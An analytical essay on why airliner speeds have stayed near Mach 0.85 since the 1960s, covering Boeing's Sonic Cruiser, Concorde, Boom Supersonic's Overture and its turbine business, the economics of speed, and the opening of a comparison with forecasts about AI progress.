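Hepperle's estimates fall in between. His Sonic Cruiser carries 200 passengers 6,500 nautical miles on about 90 tonnes of fuel, and his 767-200ER carries 181 passengers 6,600 nautical miles on 73.6 tonnes. These figures work out to about 12 percent more fuel per passenger-mile for the Sonic Cruiser. With engines that used 18 percent less fuel for the same thrust, which Hepperle thought possible, it would burn slightly less than the 767. But better engines would also have helped the Super Efficient Airplane.

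Boeing also cut the Sonic Cruiser's advertised range from more than 9,000 nautical miles in April 2001 to between 6,000 and 7,500 by February 2002.

The Sonic Cruiser could probably have flown at close to Mach 0.98, but it might well have burned more fuel than Boeing promised. Airlines had engineers who could make the same calculations as Hepperle. If they doubted Boeing's figures, their rejection of the aircraft is weaker evidence about the value of saving an hour, because they expected the plane to cost more to run than Boeing claimed.

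Some critics doubted that Boeing was serious about the Sonic Cruiser and thought it wanted to draw attention away from the Airbus A380. This was probably not its only motive, because Boeing set up new programme offices, tested the design in wind tunnels and recruited suppliers even after the market had collapsed.

### The effect of the September 2001 attacks

The attacks of 11 September 2001 came less than six months after Boeing announced the Sonic Cruiser. According to Stanford University, airlines lost $13 billion that year and $11.3 billion the next, and they put almost a thousand aircraft into storage. FlightGlobal quoted Alan Mulally, the head of Boeing's airliner business, as saying at the time, "You never make a decision about an airplane model in a downturn". An airline trying to avoid bankruptcy will care more about costs than speed, so a choice made in 2002 may not show what airlines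 would have wanted in a normal year.

But neither aircraft was due before 2008, and Boeing expected the market to have recovered by then. In Norris's report of the final decision, Mulally predicts that the new aircraft will be well timed for the recovery. Airlines have ordered for the long term in bad times before. The analyst Richard Aboulafia told The Seattle Times that Boeing was recruiting the first customers for its 777 during the recession of the early 1990s.

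Airlines' earlier enthusiasm is also poor evidence of what they would have bought, since they could praise the design without committing to buy it. No airline had placed a firm order before the attacks, and some, including Emirates, already had doubts about the extra cost and the disruption to schedules.

The September 11 attacks probably ended whatever chance the Sonic Cruiser had of a launch in 2002, but they do not explain why nobody has revived it in more than 20 years. Gillette had said that building the efficient aircraft first did not rule out a Sonic Cruiser later. Airlines have had several profitable periods since, yet neither Boeing nor Airbus has launched a near-sonic airliner. This record does not settle why the project ended, because the price of jet fuel more than tripled between 2002 and 2008, which strengthened the case for efficiency.

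The 787 also saved some passengers time without flying faster. The Taipei Times (2002) reported that Boeing was betting airlines would want smaller, efficient aircraft for direct flights between more pairs of cities. A passenger who avoids a two-hour connection saves more time than the Sonic Cruiser would have saved on most flights. Hepperle had pointed out that direct flights offered the larger gain and that conventional aircraft could fly them too.

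### What improved instead of speed

Airliners have improved a great deal since the 1960s in ways that a chart of cruise speed does not show.

| Measure | Early figure | Latest figure | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise speed | Mach 0.83 (1962) | Mach 0.85 | Less than 0.1% |
| Fuel burned by new jets per tonne carried 1 km | 100 (1970) | 57 (2024) | −1% |
| American domestic fares, after inflation | 100 (1979) | About 50 (2025) | −1.5% |
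| A passenger's risk of death per flight | 1 in 350,000 (1968–1977) | 1 in 13.7 million (2018–2022) | −7% |

The fuel series comes from *Fuel burn of new commercial jet aircraft* (Hameed and Rutherford, 2025), which modelled the jets delivered each year. It counted each passenger as 100 kg and assumed no freight on passenger flights, so the series closely follows fuel burned per passenger. An earlier analysis by the ICCT, the environmental research group Hameed and Rutherford work for, counted seats instead of passengers and found that fuel efficiency roughly doubled between 1960 and 2010.

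Boeing's *Fuel efficiency through the jet age* claims a much larger improvement, an 80 percent cut in fuel per journey since the 1960s. Hameed and Rutherford's average rate since 1960 implies a cut of just under 60 percent, although they have little data for the 1960s. Fuller aircraft may explain part of the difference. If airliners used to fly 60 percent full and now fly 83 percent full, the cut per passenger is about 70 percent.

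Fuel burn dropped quickly in the 1980s, hardly changed from 1990 to 2005, and dropped again when the 787 and other new jets arrived. Hameed and Rutherford note that a new generation of aircraft typically burns about 15 percent less than the one it replaces, so progress depends on how often manufacturers introduce one. Manufacturers introduced 32 new types and variants between 1995 and 1999 but only four between 2020 and 2024, when average fuel burn rose slightly. Boeing plans no new type after the 777X until the mid-2030s, so fuel burn may be leveling off, as speed did.

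Airlines can still save fuel by filling more seats. In 2024 they cut carbon dioxide emissions per tonne carried by 3.7 percent, mainly because their aircraft were unusually full, according to IATA's *2024 aviation emissions efficiency gains vs. rising totals*.

The fare figure comes from Airlines for America's *A4A Industry Review* and includes extra charges such as baggage fees. The number of trips per person has more than doubled over the same period. The fare series covers only American domestic flights and begins just after deregulation, so it misses any earlier fall from the arrival of jets. It also doesn't adjust for comfort, and many passengers now have less legroom than they did in 1979.

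Safety has improved most. In a 2024 study of airline safety worldwide, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was about 39 times lower in 2018–2022 than in 1968–1977. Unlike the fatal accident rate, their measure accounts for how many people on board survive. Their figures predate the 2025 crashes in Washington and Ahmedabad, which together killed more than 300 people. The Ahmedabad crash was the first fatal accident involving a 787.

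Better maintenance and air traffic control would have made faster airliners safer too, so manufacturers did not have to give up speed for these improvements. But the engineers and money that went into the 787 were not available for the Sonic Cruiser, and airlines could use the savings on fuel to lower fares for every passenger.

### Flying slower

If speed is worth so little, airlines might be expected to slow down. University of Cambridge researchers studied this as a way to reduce emissions and estimated that flying about 15 percent slower would save 5 to 7 percent of fuel and add around 50 minutes to a transatlantic flight (Robson, 2025, *Why your flight could take longer in the future*).

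At current prices, the fuel saved is worth much less than the time lost. On the $340 flight, fuel costs about $112 per passenger, so the saving is $6 to $8. The passenger loses 50 minutes, worth $52 at the official average, and the airline pays about $26 more for crew, maintenance and the aircraft. Fuel would have to cost roughly 10 to 14 times as much before the saving covered both costs. A charge of $200 per tonne of carbon dioxide would nearly double the saving.

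The saving is small partly because existing airliners have wings and engines designed for Mach 0.8 or more. A new aircraft designed for a lower speed would save more. It would suit short routes best, because flying slower adds little time to them. Cruising at Mach 0.72 instead of Mach 0.78 adds only 12 minutes to a 2,000 km flight.

The FAA's method gives each minute the same value however short the delay, so those 12 minutes are still worth about $12 per passenger. Adding the airline's extra costs, the slower speed would have to save nearly 40 percent of the fuel on a three-hour trip to pay for itself. Many travellers would hardly notice 12 minutes, though. If they ignored the delay completely, a fuel saving of about 13 percent would be enough.

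## Boom Supersonic's attempt to bring back supersonic travel

Boom Supersonic, founded in Denver in 2014, has made the most serious attempt so far to end the plateau in airliner speed. It has flown a small supersonic test aircraft, taken orders from three large airlines and fired the core of a new engine. It has not built its airliner, Overture, which the chief executive of United Airlines, one of the three customers, expects to be late.

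### Overture as planned

According to Boom Supersonic's *Boom Fact Sheet* (2025), Overture would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7, or about 1,800 km/h, and cruise at 60,000 feet. Its range of 7,871 km would cover Frankfurt to New York, which was too far for Concorde, but would not cover San Francisco to Tokyo. A 5,500 km flight would take about three hours instead of six.

Flying at Mach 1.7 instead of Mach 2 adds 27 minutes to that flight but makes the aircraft easier to build. The air at the nose reaches about 69 °C, compared with 124 °C on Concorde. Carbon-fibre composites, which are light and strong but contain resins that soften when hot, can withstand the lower temperature.

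Boom had hoped to buy its engines. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and General Electric, Safran and Pratt & Whitney declined to take part, according to InternetUA's *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026). Boom is therefore developing its own engine, Symphony. Overture would have four, each producing 40,000 pounds of thrust without afterburners. Symphony's turbofan has a 72-inch fan, narrow enough to limit drag at supersonic speed. The turbofan takes up 11 feet of the engine's 42-foot length, and the air intake and exhaust nozzle take up the rest.

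Boom Supersonic plans to use Mach cutoff over land, which keeps the sonic boom from reaching the ground. The company advertises that these flights will be 50 percent faster than today's jets, which would mean about Mach 1.3. In still air, however, the fastest an aircraft can fly without its boom reaching the ground is about Mach 1.15, or 35 percent faster than today's jets. Flying at Mach 1.3 without a boom on the ground requires a headwind of about 155 km/h, which would slow the aircraft enough that it would cross the country no sooner than at Mach 1.15 in still air.

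### Does Overture use less fuel than Concorde?

Boom Supersonic's *Why hasn’t airline travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* argues that composites, modern aerodynamics and turbofans now make a small supersonic airliner profitable at business-class fares. It attributes Concorde's failure to high fuel consumption and the difficulty of filling 100 seats at about $20,000 a ticket.

The fact sheet gives no take-off weight for Overture, so the table assumes 160 tonnes, based on the aircraft's size and thrust. Overture would be about as long as Concorde, with a wingspan a quarter wider, and its engines would have slightly more thrust at take-off than Concorde's had with reheat. That much thrust could lift an aircraft as heavy as Concorde, but Overture is probably lighter, because turbofans lose more of their thrust as the aircraft speeds up than Concorde's turbojets did. The table also assumes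 a lift-to-drag ratio a fifth better than Concorde's and engines 5 percent more efficient per kilometre. The last column shows the example jet from the first section, with 350 seats.

| | Concorde | Overture (estimate) | Modern long-haul jet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 185 tonnes | 160 tonnes | 300 tonnes |
| Lift-to-drag ratio | 7.5 | 9 | 18 |
| Speed / specific fuel consumption | 1,780 km | 1,870 km | 1,500 km |
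| Fuel per km at take-off weight | 13.9 kg | 9.5 kg | 11.1 kg |
| Seats | 100 | 60–80 | 350 |
| **Fuel per seat per km** | **0.14 kg** | **0.12–0.16 kg** | **0.03 kg** |

On these assumptions, Overture burns almost a third less fuel per kilometre than Concorde, but it has 20 to 40 percent fewer seats, so fuel use per seat is about the same. If Overture weighed only 130 tonnes, it would burn between 0.10 and 0.13 kg per seat-kilometre.

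Overture would burn about four to five times as much fuel per seat as an ordinary jet. In 2018, the ICCT estimated that Boom's earlier design, a 55-seat aircraft meant to fly at Mach 2.2, would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as subsonic aircraft. In the best case, it would burn three times as much per passenger as subsonic business class.

The comparison with business class matters most because Boom wants those passengers. If a business-class seat takes up two and a half times as much room as the average seat, it accounts for about 0.08 kg of fuel per kilometre, and Overture would burn 1.5 to 2 times as much. On a 5,500 km flight, with fuel at $0.80 a kilogram, the extra fuel would cost $130 to $260 a seat. The flight is three hours shorter, so the passenger would pay $42 to $84 for each hour saved. The FAA values a business traveller's time at about $84 an hour, so the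 fuel bill alone does not rule Overture out.

Boom's economics are better than Concorde's mainly because supersonic travel can now be compared with business class. Airlines already sell thousands of business-class seats a day, which require a lot of space and fuel per passenger.

### Fares and the size of the market

Boom Supersonic promises an all-premium cabin at fares similar to today's business class. If that means $2,500 each way across the Atlantic, a 70-seat Overture flying 80 percent full would bring in $140,000 a crossing. Fuel would cost about $31,000. The aircraft's list price in 2021 was $200 million. If financing and depreciation cost 10 percent of that each year, and each aircraft made 1,000 crossings a year, they would add $20,000 a crossing. That would leave about $89,000 for crew, maintenance, airport charges and everything else, or about $36,500 if half the seats were empty.

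A thousand crossings a year, or about three a day, is reasonable, since the NASA-funded timetable study of 1977 found that aircraft flying at Mach 1.4 to 2 did roughly 1.6 to 2.1 times the work of subsonic ones on the North Atlantic. Maintenance costs are harder to predict, and they grew faster than any other cost on Concorde's small fleet.

The price also depends on how many aircraft Boom can sell. If development cost $8 billion in total, it would add $8 million to the cost of each one in a run of 1,000, $62 million in a run of 130, and $229 million in a run of 35, which is more than the list price.

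Boom says there is a market for more than 1,000 aircraft even without supersonic flight over land. A fleet of that size, used as above, would carry 56 million passengers a year. IATA, the airlines' trade association, counted about 117 million first- and business-class passengers on all international flights in 2024. Boom would need nearly half of them, although many fly routes that are too short to save much time, mostly over land, or beyond Overture's range. A fleet of 130 would need about 7 million passengers, or 6 percent. That is far more plausible, but still about 80 times as many people a day as British Airways carried on Concorde.

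Overnight travel further reduces demand for supersonic flights. Most flights from New York to London leave in the evening, so a passenger in a flat bed loses little working time, and arriving three hours sooner would leave less time to sleep. Speed is more valuable going west, where a traveller could leave London at nine in the morning and reach New York before eight, local time.

Overture could also draw passengers away from an airline's own subsonic flights. Business-class fares help pay for the large jets that carry everyone else, so an airline that moves business-class passengers to Overture has to replace the revenue or cut the service. The airline gains only from passengers it wins from rivals and from any extra fare it can charge.

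### What the orders commit airlines to

Boom puts its order book at 130 aircraft.

| Airline | Date | Purchase agreement or deposit | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Airlines | 2017 | | 20 |
| United | June 2021 | 15 | 35 |
| American | August 2022 | up to 20 | 40 |
| **Total** | | **up to 35** | **95** |

Almost three-quarters of the total are options, which airlines don't have to exercise. United has to buy its 15 aircraft only if Overture meets the airline's requirements, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026). The 35 aircraft that United and American have come closest to buying would take Boom's first assembly line, in North Carolina, about a year to build.

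Airlines never exercised most of their options to buy Concorde. The Overture orders show that large airlines think the idea is worth a modest stake, but they are poor evidence of how many aircraft airlines would buy at full price.

### Progress so far

Boom's test aircraft, XB-1, has a single seat, a wingspan of 21 feet and three small engines of an existing design. It first flew in March 2024. In January 2025 it made the first piloted civil supersonic flight since Concorde's retirement, according to Aerospace Manufacturing and Design's *Boom Supersonic*. Boom ended the XB-1 programme the next month after 13 flights and six supersonic runs.

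XB-1 showed that a private company could design a supersonic aircraft and fly it safely. But its engines produced a thirteenth of the thrust planned for Overture, and its first supersonic flight reached only about Mach 1.1. It did not test the Symphony engine or a long cruise at Mach 1.7, which account for most of Overture's technical risk.

The engine passed its first test on 21 November 2026. Ryan (2026), in *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*, describes a prototype called Sprint Core, with about 2,000 sensors. A core is the hot centre of a jet engine, where a compressor squeezes air, fuel burns in it, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. These parts had never run together. InternetUA reports that the core started on the second attempt and reached 6,500 revolutions per minute in a short run, and that the team had given it a less than 50% chance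 of starting.

Boom fired the core five days before Thanksgiving, the deadline it had set. It has been less reliable about longer-term dates.

| Date of statement | Expected schedule for Overture |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | First aircraft in 2025, test flights in 2026, passengers before 2030 |
| December 2025 | Test flights in 2027, passengers by 2030 |
| June 2026 | First deliveries in 2029 |
| October 2026 | "It's not going to happen in '29" (Scott Kirby, United's chief executive) |

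The first row comes from Slashdot's *United Airlines Wants To Bring Back Supersonic Air Travel*, the second from Quartz and the third from Aerospace America. Kirby did not say whether he meant certification or the first passenger flight. He has also given Overture a 50-50 chance of ever entering service, according to BoltFlight's *A Supersonic Dream Balancing Between Vision and Reality*.

Kirby has good reason to doubt the 2029 date. Boom hopes to run a complete Symphony engine in mid-2027. CFM, one of the world's most experienced engine makers, first ran its complete LEAP engine in September 2013, and airlines began flying with it in August 2016. At that pace, Symphony would be ready for passengers in mid-2030. Boom will probably take longer because it is certifying its first engine and its first airliner at the same time.

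### Turbines for data centres

In December 2025 Boom announced that it would also sell a 42-megawatt gas turbine, Superpower, to generate electricity for AI data centres. Crusoe, which builds data centres, ordered 29, and Boom raised $300 million from investors.

Blake Scholl, Boom's founder and chief executive, explains in *AI Needs More Power Than the Grid Can Deliver* how the Superpower turbine is related to the Symphony jet engine. The two have the same core, but Superpower replaces the fan with two more compressor stages and a separate turbine that drives a generator. Many existing power turbines of this size derive from subsonic jet engines, which take in very cold air at cruising height. These power turbines can lose up to 30 percent of their power at 110 °F (43 °C). Symphony has to take in air at about 160 °F (71 °C) for hours at a time, so Scholl expects its core to keep its full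 power on a hot day in Texas.

Scholl argues that the turbines will speed up Overture's development by funding it and by testing its engine for hundreds of thousands of hours. That total is realistic. If Crusoe's 29 turbines each ran for 8,000 hours a year, they would log 232,000 hours in the first year, compared with about 5,500 flight hours in Concorde's whole test programme. That much use should show how quickly the hottest parts wear out.

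Running the power turbines would still leave much of the aircraft engine untested. A power turbine runs steadily near the ground on natural gas, while an airliner's engine burns jet fuel, heats up and cools down on every flight, and has to restart in thin air if it stops. Boom would also learn nothing from the turbines about Symphony's fan or its intake, the part that gave Concorde's engineers much trouble.

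The financial argument is weaker. PaxEx.Aero's *Boom Pivots to Power* points out that Overture will cost billions to build and certify, while the Crusoe contract is worth about $1.25 billion, or about $43 million per turbine, and only part of that is profit. Boom Supersonic's *FlyBy* (2026) describes a factory meant to make 2 gigawatts of turbines a year, or about 48 turbines. If a fifth of the revenue were profit, Boom would earn about $410 million a year and need almost 20 years to cover an $8 billion programme. With twice the margin, it would need about 10 years. To pay for Overture by the early 2030s, Boom would have to make the factory several times larger or use its turbine business to attract other investors.

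The turbine market could also weaken before Boom delivers anything. Scholl's case depends partly on established manufacturers being sold out for the rest of the decade. In November 2026 SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, cancelled orders for 13 gigawatts of gas turbines for data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Softbank loses $3.7 billion on canceled AI data center gas turbine orders*. The cancelled orders total more than ten times Crusoe's order and may free up capacity at Boom's competitors. Boom plans to begin deliveries in mid-2027, about when it hopes to run its first complete engine, so it would have little time to fix any problems.

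Scholl told Skift that the turbines would not distract Boom from supersonic flight, while the travel blog View from the Wing calls the plan to fund the airliner with turbines a long shot. Boom would develop the core first whether it intended to build Overture or leave aviation, so that work doesn't show which it plans to do. Spending on parts that only the airliner needs, such as the fan, intake and wing, would be better evidence. If turbines prove profitable and Overture still looks risky, investors will have a strong reason to prefer more turbines.

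### Business jets near Mach 1

Some buyers already pay for a little more speed. In 2025 regulators certified the Global 8000, a business jet from the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier, with a top speed of Mach 0.95. It costs about $80 million and carries up to 19 people. Flying 5,500 km at Mach 0.95 instead of Mach 0.85 would save almost 40 minutes. The aircraft reaches its full advertised range only at about Mach 0.85, so even these owners have to give up some speed on the longest flights.

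A private jet owner can decide that saving 40 minutes is worth the fuel, but an airline has to find hundreds of passengers who agree, all on the same route at the same time. The owner also does not need the aircraft to earn back its price. With 19 seats, the Global 8000 costs about $4.2 million a seat, compared with $2.9 million for a 70-seat Overture at its 2021 list price and about $1 million for an Airbus A350-1000.

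A business jet saves time mainly on the ground. If an airline passenger spends four hours getting to and through airports and a business jet passenger spends one, a 5,500 km journey takes about seven hours in total on either Overture or a business jet flying at Mach 0.85. The people who value their time most can therefore already match Overture's journey time, and they can choose their airport and departure time.

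A supersonic business jet would save them more, but Boom notes that three-quarters of business jet miles are over land, where the American ban has ruled out supersonic flight. Aerion, an American company, still designed one to fly at Mach 1.4. It reported orders worth $11.2 billion but could not raise the money to build the aircraft, and it closed in 2021.

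## Whether the limit on airliner speed was physical, economic or legal

Western manufacturers have made five major attempts to sell airlines a jet faster than the Boeing 707. Four have ended, and Boom is still working on the fifth, Overture.

| Aircraft | Could engineers build it? | Who paid for development | What stopped it | What airlines bought instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convair 990 | Yes, slightly below the promised speed | The manufacturer | Small time saving, fewer seats, high fuel burn | Boeing 707 and 720, Douglas DC-8 |
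| Concorde | Yes | British and French taxpayers | High cost per seat, short range | Boeing 747 |
| Boeing 2707 | Unproven, since Boeing finished no prototype | Mostly the American government | Congress ended the funding over cost and noise | Boeing 747 |
| Sonic Cruiser | Probably | Boeing | Airlines preferred lower operating costs | Boeing 787 |
| Overture | Not yet known | Private investors, with some airline deposits | Still in development | Existing subsonic jets |

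Nobody abandoned any of these aircraft because it proved impossible to build. The 2707 came closest, since Boeing had to start again when its first design grew too heavy. In all four finished cases, airlines bought jets that cruised at about the 707's speed and cost less per seat. The cases are not independent, though, because Concorde and the 2707 relied on similar forecasts and lost their customers to the same rival.

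Writers disagree about why airliners stopped getting faster. Some blame drag, some blame laws and governments, and some think existing jets were fast enough.

### The physics of drag

Mark Drela of MIT cites fuel economy first, but also the shape of the wing. According to the MIT School of Engineering, the 707's wing was swept back 35 degrees and the Boeing 777's 31.6 degrees. By the simple theory of swept wings, that change alone should have made the 777 about 4 percent slower. It cruises at Mach 0.84, about as fast as the 707, because its wing has a better cross-section. With the 707's sweep, it might have reached Mach 0.87, which would save 14 minutes on a 5,500 km flight. Boeing instead used the better cross-section to make the wing lighter and cheaper.

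The fuel penalty is much larger above Mach 1. In 2022 the ICCT estimated that a 75-seat aircraft flying at Mach 1.7, much like Boom Supersonic's Overture, would burn seven to nine times as much fuel per seat as subsonic aircraft. Boom objects that such studies compare an all-business cabin with one that is mostly economy class. The objection is fair, but Overture would probably still burn 1.5 to 2 times as much fuel per seat as subsonic business class.

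*Concorde An Engineering Failure* argues that Concorde was bound to fail because Britain began without a powerful enough engine. London to New York was at the limit of its range, and flights from Washington had to carry fewer passengers. But Concorde flew the Atlantic for 27 years, so the lack of power raised the cost of flights but did not prevent them.

Drag explains the Convair 990 and Concorde well, but it explains the Sonic Cruiser less well, because Boeing expected a slower design to burn only about 10 percent less fuel. Besides fuel, Drela cites the sonic boom, which he calls "pretty much a show-stopper" for supersonic airliners. That explanation is partly legal.

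### Laws and governments

Boom Supersonic blames governments. It says Cold War rivalry led them to pay for supersonic airliners that were too large and inefficient to fill at the necessary fares, and that the American ban on supersonic flight over land then removed the reason to design better ones. The Foundation for Economic Education, an American free-market group, similarly argues in *Innovation for commercial flight has died off* (2016) that manufacturers turned to making flights safer and cheaper because the ban had left little incentive to make them faster.

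The dates count against a simple version of this argument. When the ban took effect in 1973, cruise speed had been flat for about a decade, and the 2707 and most of the options on Concorde had already been cancelled. The Sonic Cruiser would have flown just below Mach 1, so the ban did not apply to it. FEE also cites the absolute speed record as evidence of stagnation, but air force crews set that record, and the ban covers only civil aircraft.

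However, the table leaves out aircraft that nobody started, and the ban probably did most of its harm by discouraging those projects. Boom says that Dassault, Gulfstream and Cessna all looked at supersonic business jets and decided they made no sense until owners could fly them at supersonic speeds over land. A small jet for rich buyers would have been a cheaper way to gain experience than a 100-seat airliner.

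The ban can also raise fuel costs. ASCENT (2019), an FAA-funded group of universities, assumed that one supersonic design would have a lift-to-drag ratio of 8 and a specific fuel consumption of 1.03 per hour at Mach 2.2, and 13 and 1.20 per hour at Mach 0.95. By the Breguet equation, slowing to Mach 0.95 over land would increase the fuel burned per kilometre by about two-thirds, because the better lift-to-drag ratio does not make up for flying at less than half the speed. These figures are engineers' judgements about one design, and Concorde burned about the same amount per kilometre at supersonic and subsonic cruise.

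Boom Supersonic suspects that regulators wanted to protect American manufacturers from Concorde, because a rule about noise would have limited noise rather than speed. The FAA's explanation, that nobody in 1973 could say how much sonic boom was acceptable, is more convincing. The FAA proposed the ban in 1970, when the American government was still paying for the Boeing 2707, which the ban would also have hurt. And when the FAA set take-off and landing noise limits for supersonic aircraft in 1978, it exempted every Concorde that flew before 1980.

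Government control probably made Concorde and the 2707 harder to sell, but most airlines also turned down the Convair 990 and the Sonic Cruiser, whose speeds were chosen by private companies. Without public money, there would probably have been no supersonic airliner in the 1970s.

Boom has a commercial interest in this dispute. It would gain if the ban ended, and it needs investors to believe that Concorde failed because of mistakes a new company can avoid. It also has to argue that Overture can succeed even if the ban that held back supersonic travel for decades remains. newmobility.news reports that Boom designed Overture to be profitable on its 600 or more ocean routes alone. Boom says better technology and growth in travel have now made the ocean market big enough.

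One Mile at a Time's *Boom CEO Makes Business Case For Supersonic Travel (It’s A Stretch)* casts doubt on Boom's estimate of 1,000 aircraft. It suggests that the estimate assumes Boom could win an entire market, including routes Overture could fly only with a refuelling stop. Quartz quotes Boom's chief executive, Blake Scholl, as saying that Concorde failed because it was too expensive to operate and that the main task is to "break the economic barrier".

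### Were existing jets fast enough?

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer, thinks airliners stopped getting faster partly because they were already good enough. In his talk *Web Design* (Idle Words, 2014), which makes the same argument about computers, he says very few people needed to cross an ocean in three hours instead of six. He had just flown from Switzerland to San Francisco in eleven hours for about $1,000, and he thinks being able to get anywhere in the world in a day is enough. He also mentions the rising cost of speed and the harm from sonic booms.

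The Sonic Cruiser fits his view best, because airlines could have saved passengers about an hour but chose lower costs. Concorde fits less well, because passengers in its farewell sale paid British Airways between £143 and £286 for each hour saved.

The speed that passengers consider good enough depends on the price. Nearly everyone would choose a three-hour crossing over a six-hour one if the fares were the same. That speed is also hard to predict. Piston airliners could already cross the Atlantic overnight, and the aircraft industry at first expected to sell few jets.

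### How steeply the cost of speed rises

The limit on airliner speed was economic rather than physical in the sense that engineers could build a faster airliner, but that description doesn't explain why the faster airliner cost so much. A more useful question is how steeply cost rises with speed, and whether the amount passengers will pay rises as fast.

For a passenger, the value of flying 1 km/h faster is

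value of time × distance / speed²

On a 5,500 km flight, an extra 1 km/h saves 98 seconds at 450 km/h, 24 seconds at 900 km/h and 6 seconds at 1,800 km/h. Each doubling of speed cuts the time saved by an extra 1 km/h to a quarter.

Until about 1960, faster airliners cost less per seat to run, so airlines would have had good reason to buy the 707 even if passengers had placed no value on their time.

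The cost of flying rises very steeply near Mach 1. The cheapest speed for a typical long-haul jet was Mach 0.83, counting only the airline's own costs. If the jet carries 290 people who each value an hour at $62, the current official average, their time is worth about $18,000 an hour. Including this along with the airline's hourly costs of $5,000 raises the best speed only to Mach 0.87, which would shorten a 5,500 km flight by 17 minutes. Passengers would have to value an hour at about $130 before Mach 0.89 became the best speed, because going from Mach 0.87 to Mach 0.89 adds 2 percent to the speed and 13 percent to the fuel burn.

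Small steps towards Mach 1 are therefore not worth the cost at almost any plausible value of time, at least with an ordinary airliner's wing. A jump well past Mach 1 can be better value, because drag no longer climbs so steeply and the time saved is much larger. The ICCT's *Environmental performance of emerging supersonic transport aircraft* cites an estimate that a 55-seat supersonic aircraft would burn about 1,220 kg of fuel per passenger on a return trip between New York and London. That is 610 kg each way, compared with about 200 kg on a modern jet. At $0.80 a kilogram, the extra fuel costs about $330. Flying at Mach 2.2 saves 3.8 hours, so each hour saved costs about $86 in fuel alone.

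That is slightly more than the official value of even a business traveller's hour, so for most people the fuel would cost more than the time saved is worth, before counting maintenance and the price of the aircraft. People who now pay for business class are a better market, because their seats already use more fuel.

An economic limit can move. If designers raised the aircraft's lift-to-drag ratio by half, it would burn about a third less fuel, and the extra fuel would cost only about $44 for each hour saved. Rising incomes also help, since richer people will generally pay more to save an hour. American output per person, adjusted for inflation, has more than doubled since 1976. Spending more on development does not move the limit in the same way. Britain and France spent heavily on Concorde, but it still used several times as much fuel per seat as its rivals.

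### Ocean routes as a test

Ocean routes offer the best test of these explanations because the ban on overland supersonic flight never applied there. If the ban had been the main obstacle, supersonic airliners should have done well over the Atlantic. British Airways got its Concordes for far less than they cost to build, so the sales lost to the ban did little to raise its costs. Even so, New York was its only regular year-round Concorde route to last. This suggests that flying Concorde cost more than most passengers would pay. But Concorde was a 1960s design with a short range, so it is weaker evidence about newer aircraft.

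In the 1990s NASA and American manufacturers worked on a 300-seat airliner that would fly at Mach 2.4, mostly over oceans. They gave up in 1999, when airport noise limits were tightening and it was still difficult to match the cost per seat of subsonic jets. The law therefore affects ocean routes too, through limits on take-off noise. Since 1994 the FAA's policy has been that a new supersonic airliner must cause no more noise around airports than a subsonic one.

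A NASA-funded study gives Boom some support. SpaceWorks, an engineering company in Atlanta, modelled supersonic airliners on the top 90 ocean routes to and from the United States. Many of the designs that made economic sense weighed less than 300,000 pounds (136 tonnes), and SpaceWorks thought these lighter aircraft had the best chance of meeting future noise rules. The result depends on the model's assumptions about costs and fares, which no airline has tested.

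Overture could provide stronger evidence. If it makes money over the oceans at full price, the likely reason will be better technology or greater demand, since the law on those routes has not been relaxed. If it fails there but airlines order supersonic aircraft once they can fly them over land, the legal explanation will look stronger. If passengers refuse to pay even slightly more than a business-class fare to save three hours, that would support Cegłowski's view.

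Qantas's planned non-stop flights between Sydney and London will be a simpler test. Comparing their fares with those on one-stop flights will give some idea of what passengers will pay to save a few hours, though not an exact figure, because some people will pay extra just to avoid changing planes.

### Plateaus in other technologies

Many technologies have stopped improving for decades. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers eleven data series, including the fuel efficiency of tractors, the land speed record and the span of bridges. It counts 18 plateaus. They lasted between 5 and 53 years, with an average of 21 years.

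Airliner speed is not among the eleven. If its plateau began in 1962, it has lasted 64 years, longer than any in the survey. But whether there is a plateau depends on the measure. A chart of the fastest airliner in service would jump in 1976, when Concorde began flying passengers, and fall back in 2003.

AI Impacts lists six possible causes of plateaus:

- a fundamental physical limit
- a basic design that engineers have refined as far as it will go
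- limits to the size of the system that uses the technology
- changes in the cost of inputs such as fuel
- a shift of research to other goals
- regulation

Several of these apply to airliners at once. The 787 has the same basic layout as the 707, more expensive fuel made efficiency more valuable, manufacturers put their research into saving fuel, and the law closed the overland market to supersonic airliners. Each improvement in range or speed also becomes worth less to buyers than the one before, which mattered but is not on the list. AI Impacts does not match causes to particular plateaus, so we can't tell from its survey how often the limit was economic.

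AI Impacts identified the plateaus by looking for visible changes in the data, without statistical analysis. Records come at irregular intervals even when a technology improves steadily, so a chance gap can look like a plateau. Suppose people break a record at random times, once every five years on average. The chance that a given gap lasts more than ten years is e^(−10/5), or about 14 percent. A series of 20 records would contain two or three such gaps by chance.

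The average length is uncertain too. AI Impacts notes that the energy of particle accelerators kept rising, though more slowly, during two of the 18 plateaus. Three others were still going when their data ended, so they may have lasted much longer. The land speed series ends with the 1997 record, so it leaves out the long gap since then.

Progress resumed in the remaining 13 cases, so a long pause is poor evidence that a technology has reached its final limit. Luck is unlikely to explain the plateau in airliner speed, because manufacturers have introduced dozens of new types since 1962 and could have designed any of them to fly faster.

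## What the airliner plateau suggests about AI

Several writers have used the history of airliner speed to predict that progress in artificial intelligence (AI) will soon level off. Others accept the history but say it cannot show when AI will slow down. Similar growth curves are weak evidence either way, because many kinds of growth look alike until they stop. It is more useful to ask whether the conditions that held airliners near Mach 0.85 also apply to AI. Those conditions were that flying faster cost more than most passengers would pay, airlines could buy cheaper aircraft that did nearly the same job, and the law closed part of the market.

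### Early predictions of a plateau

Cegłowski made the comparison in a 2014 talk posted on Idle Words, before the current AI boom. He predicted that the internet of 2060 would look recognisably like the internet of 2014. His best evidence was clock speed, the number of steps a computer chip takes each second, which had risen for decades until heat stopped it around 2005. Intel had been working on a 7 GHz chip that gave off 150 watts, but switched to putting several slower processors, called cores, on one chip. Cegłowski thought Intel could probably build a 20 GHz chip, just as Boeing could build a Mach 3 airliner, but that most people didn't need one.

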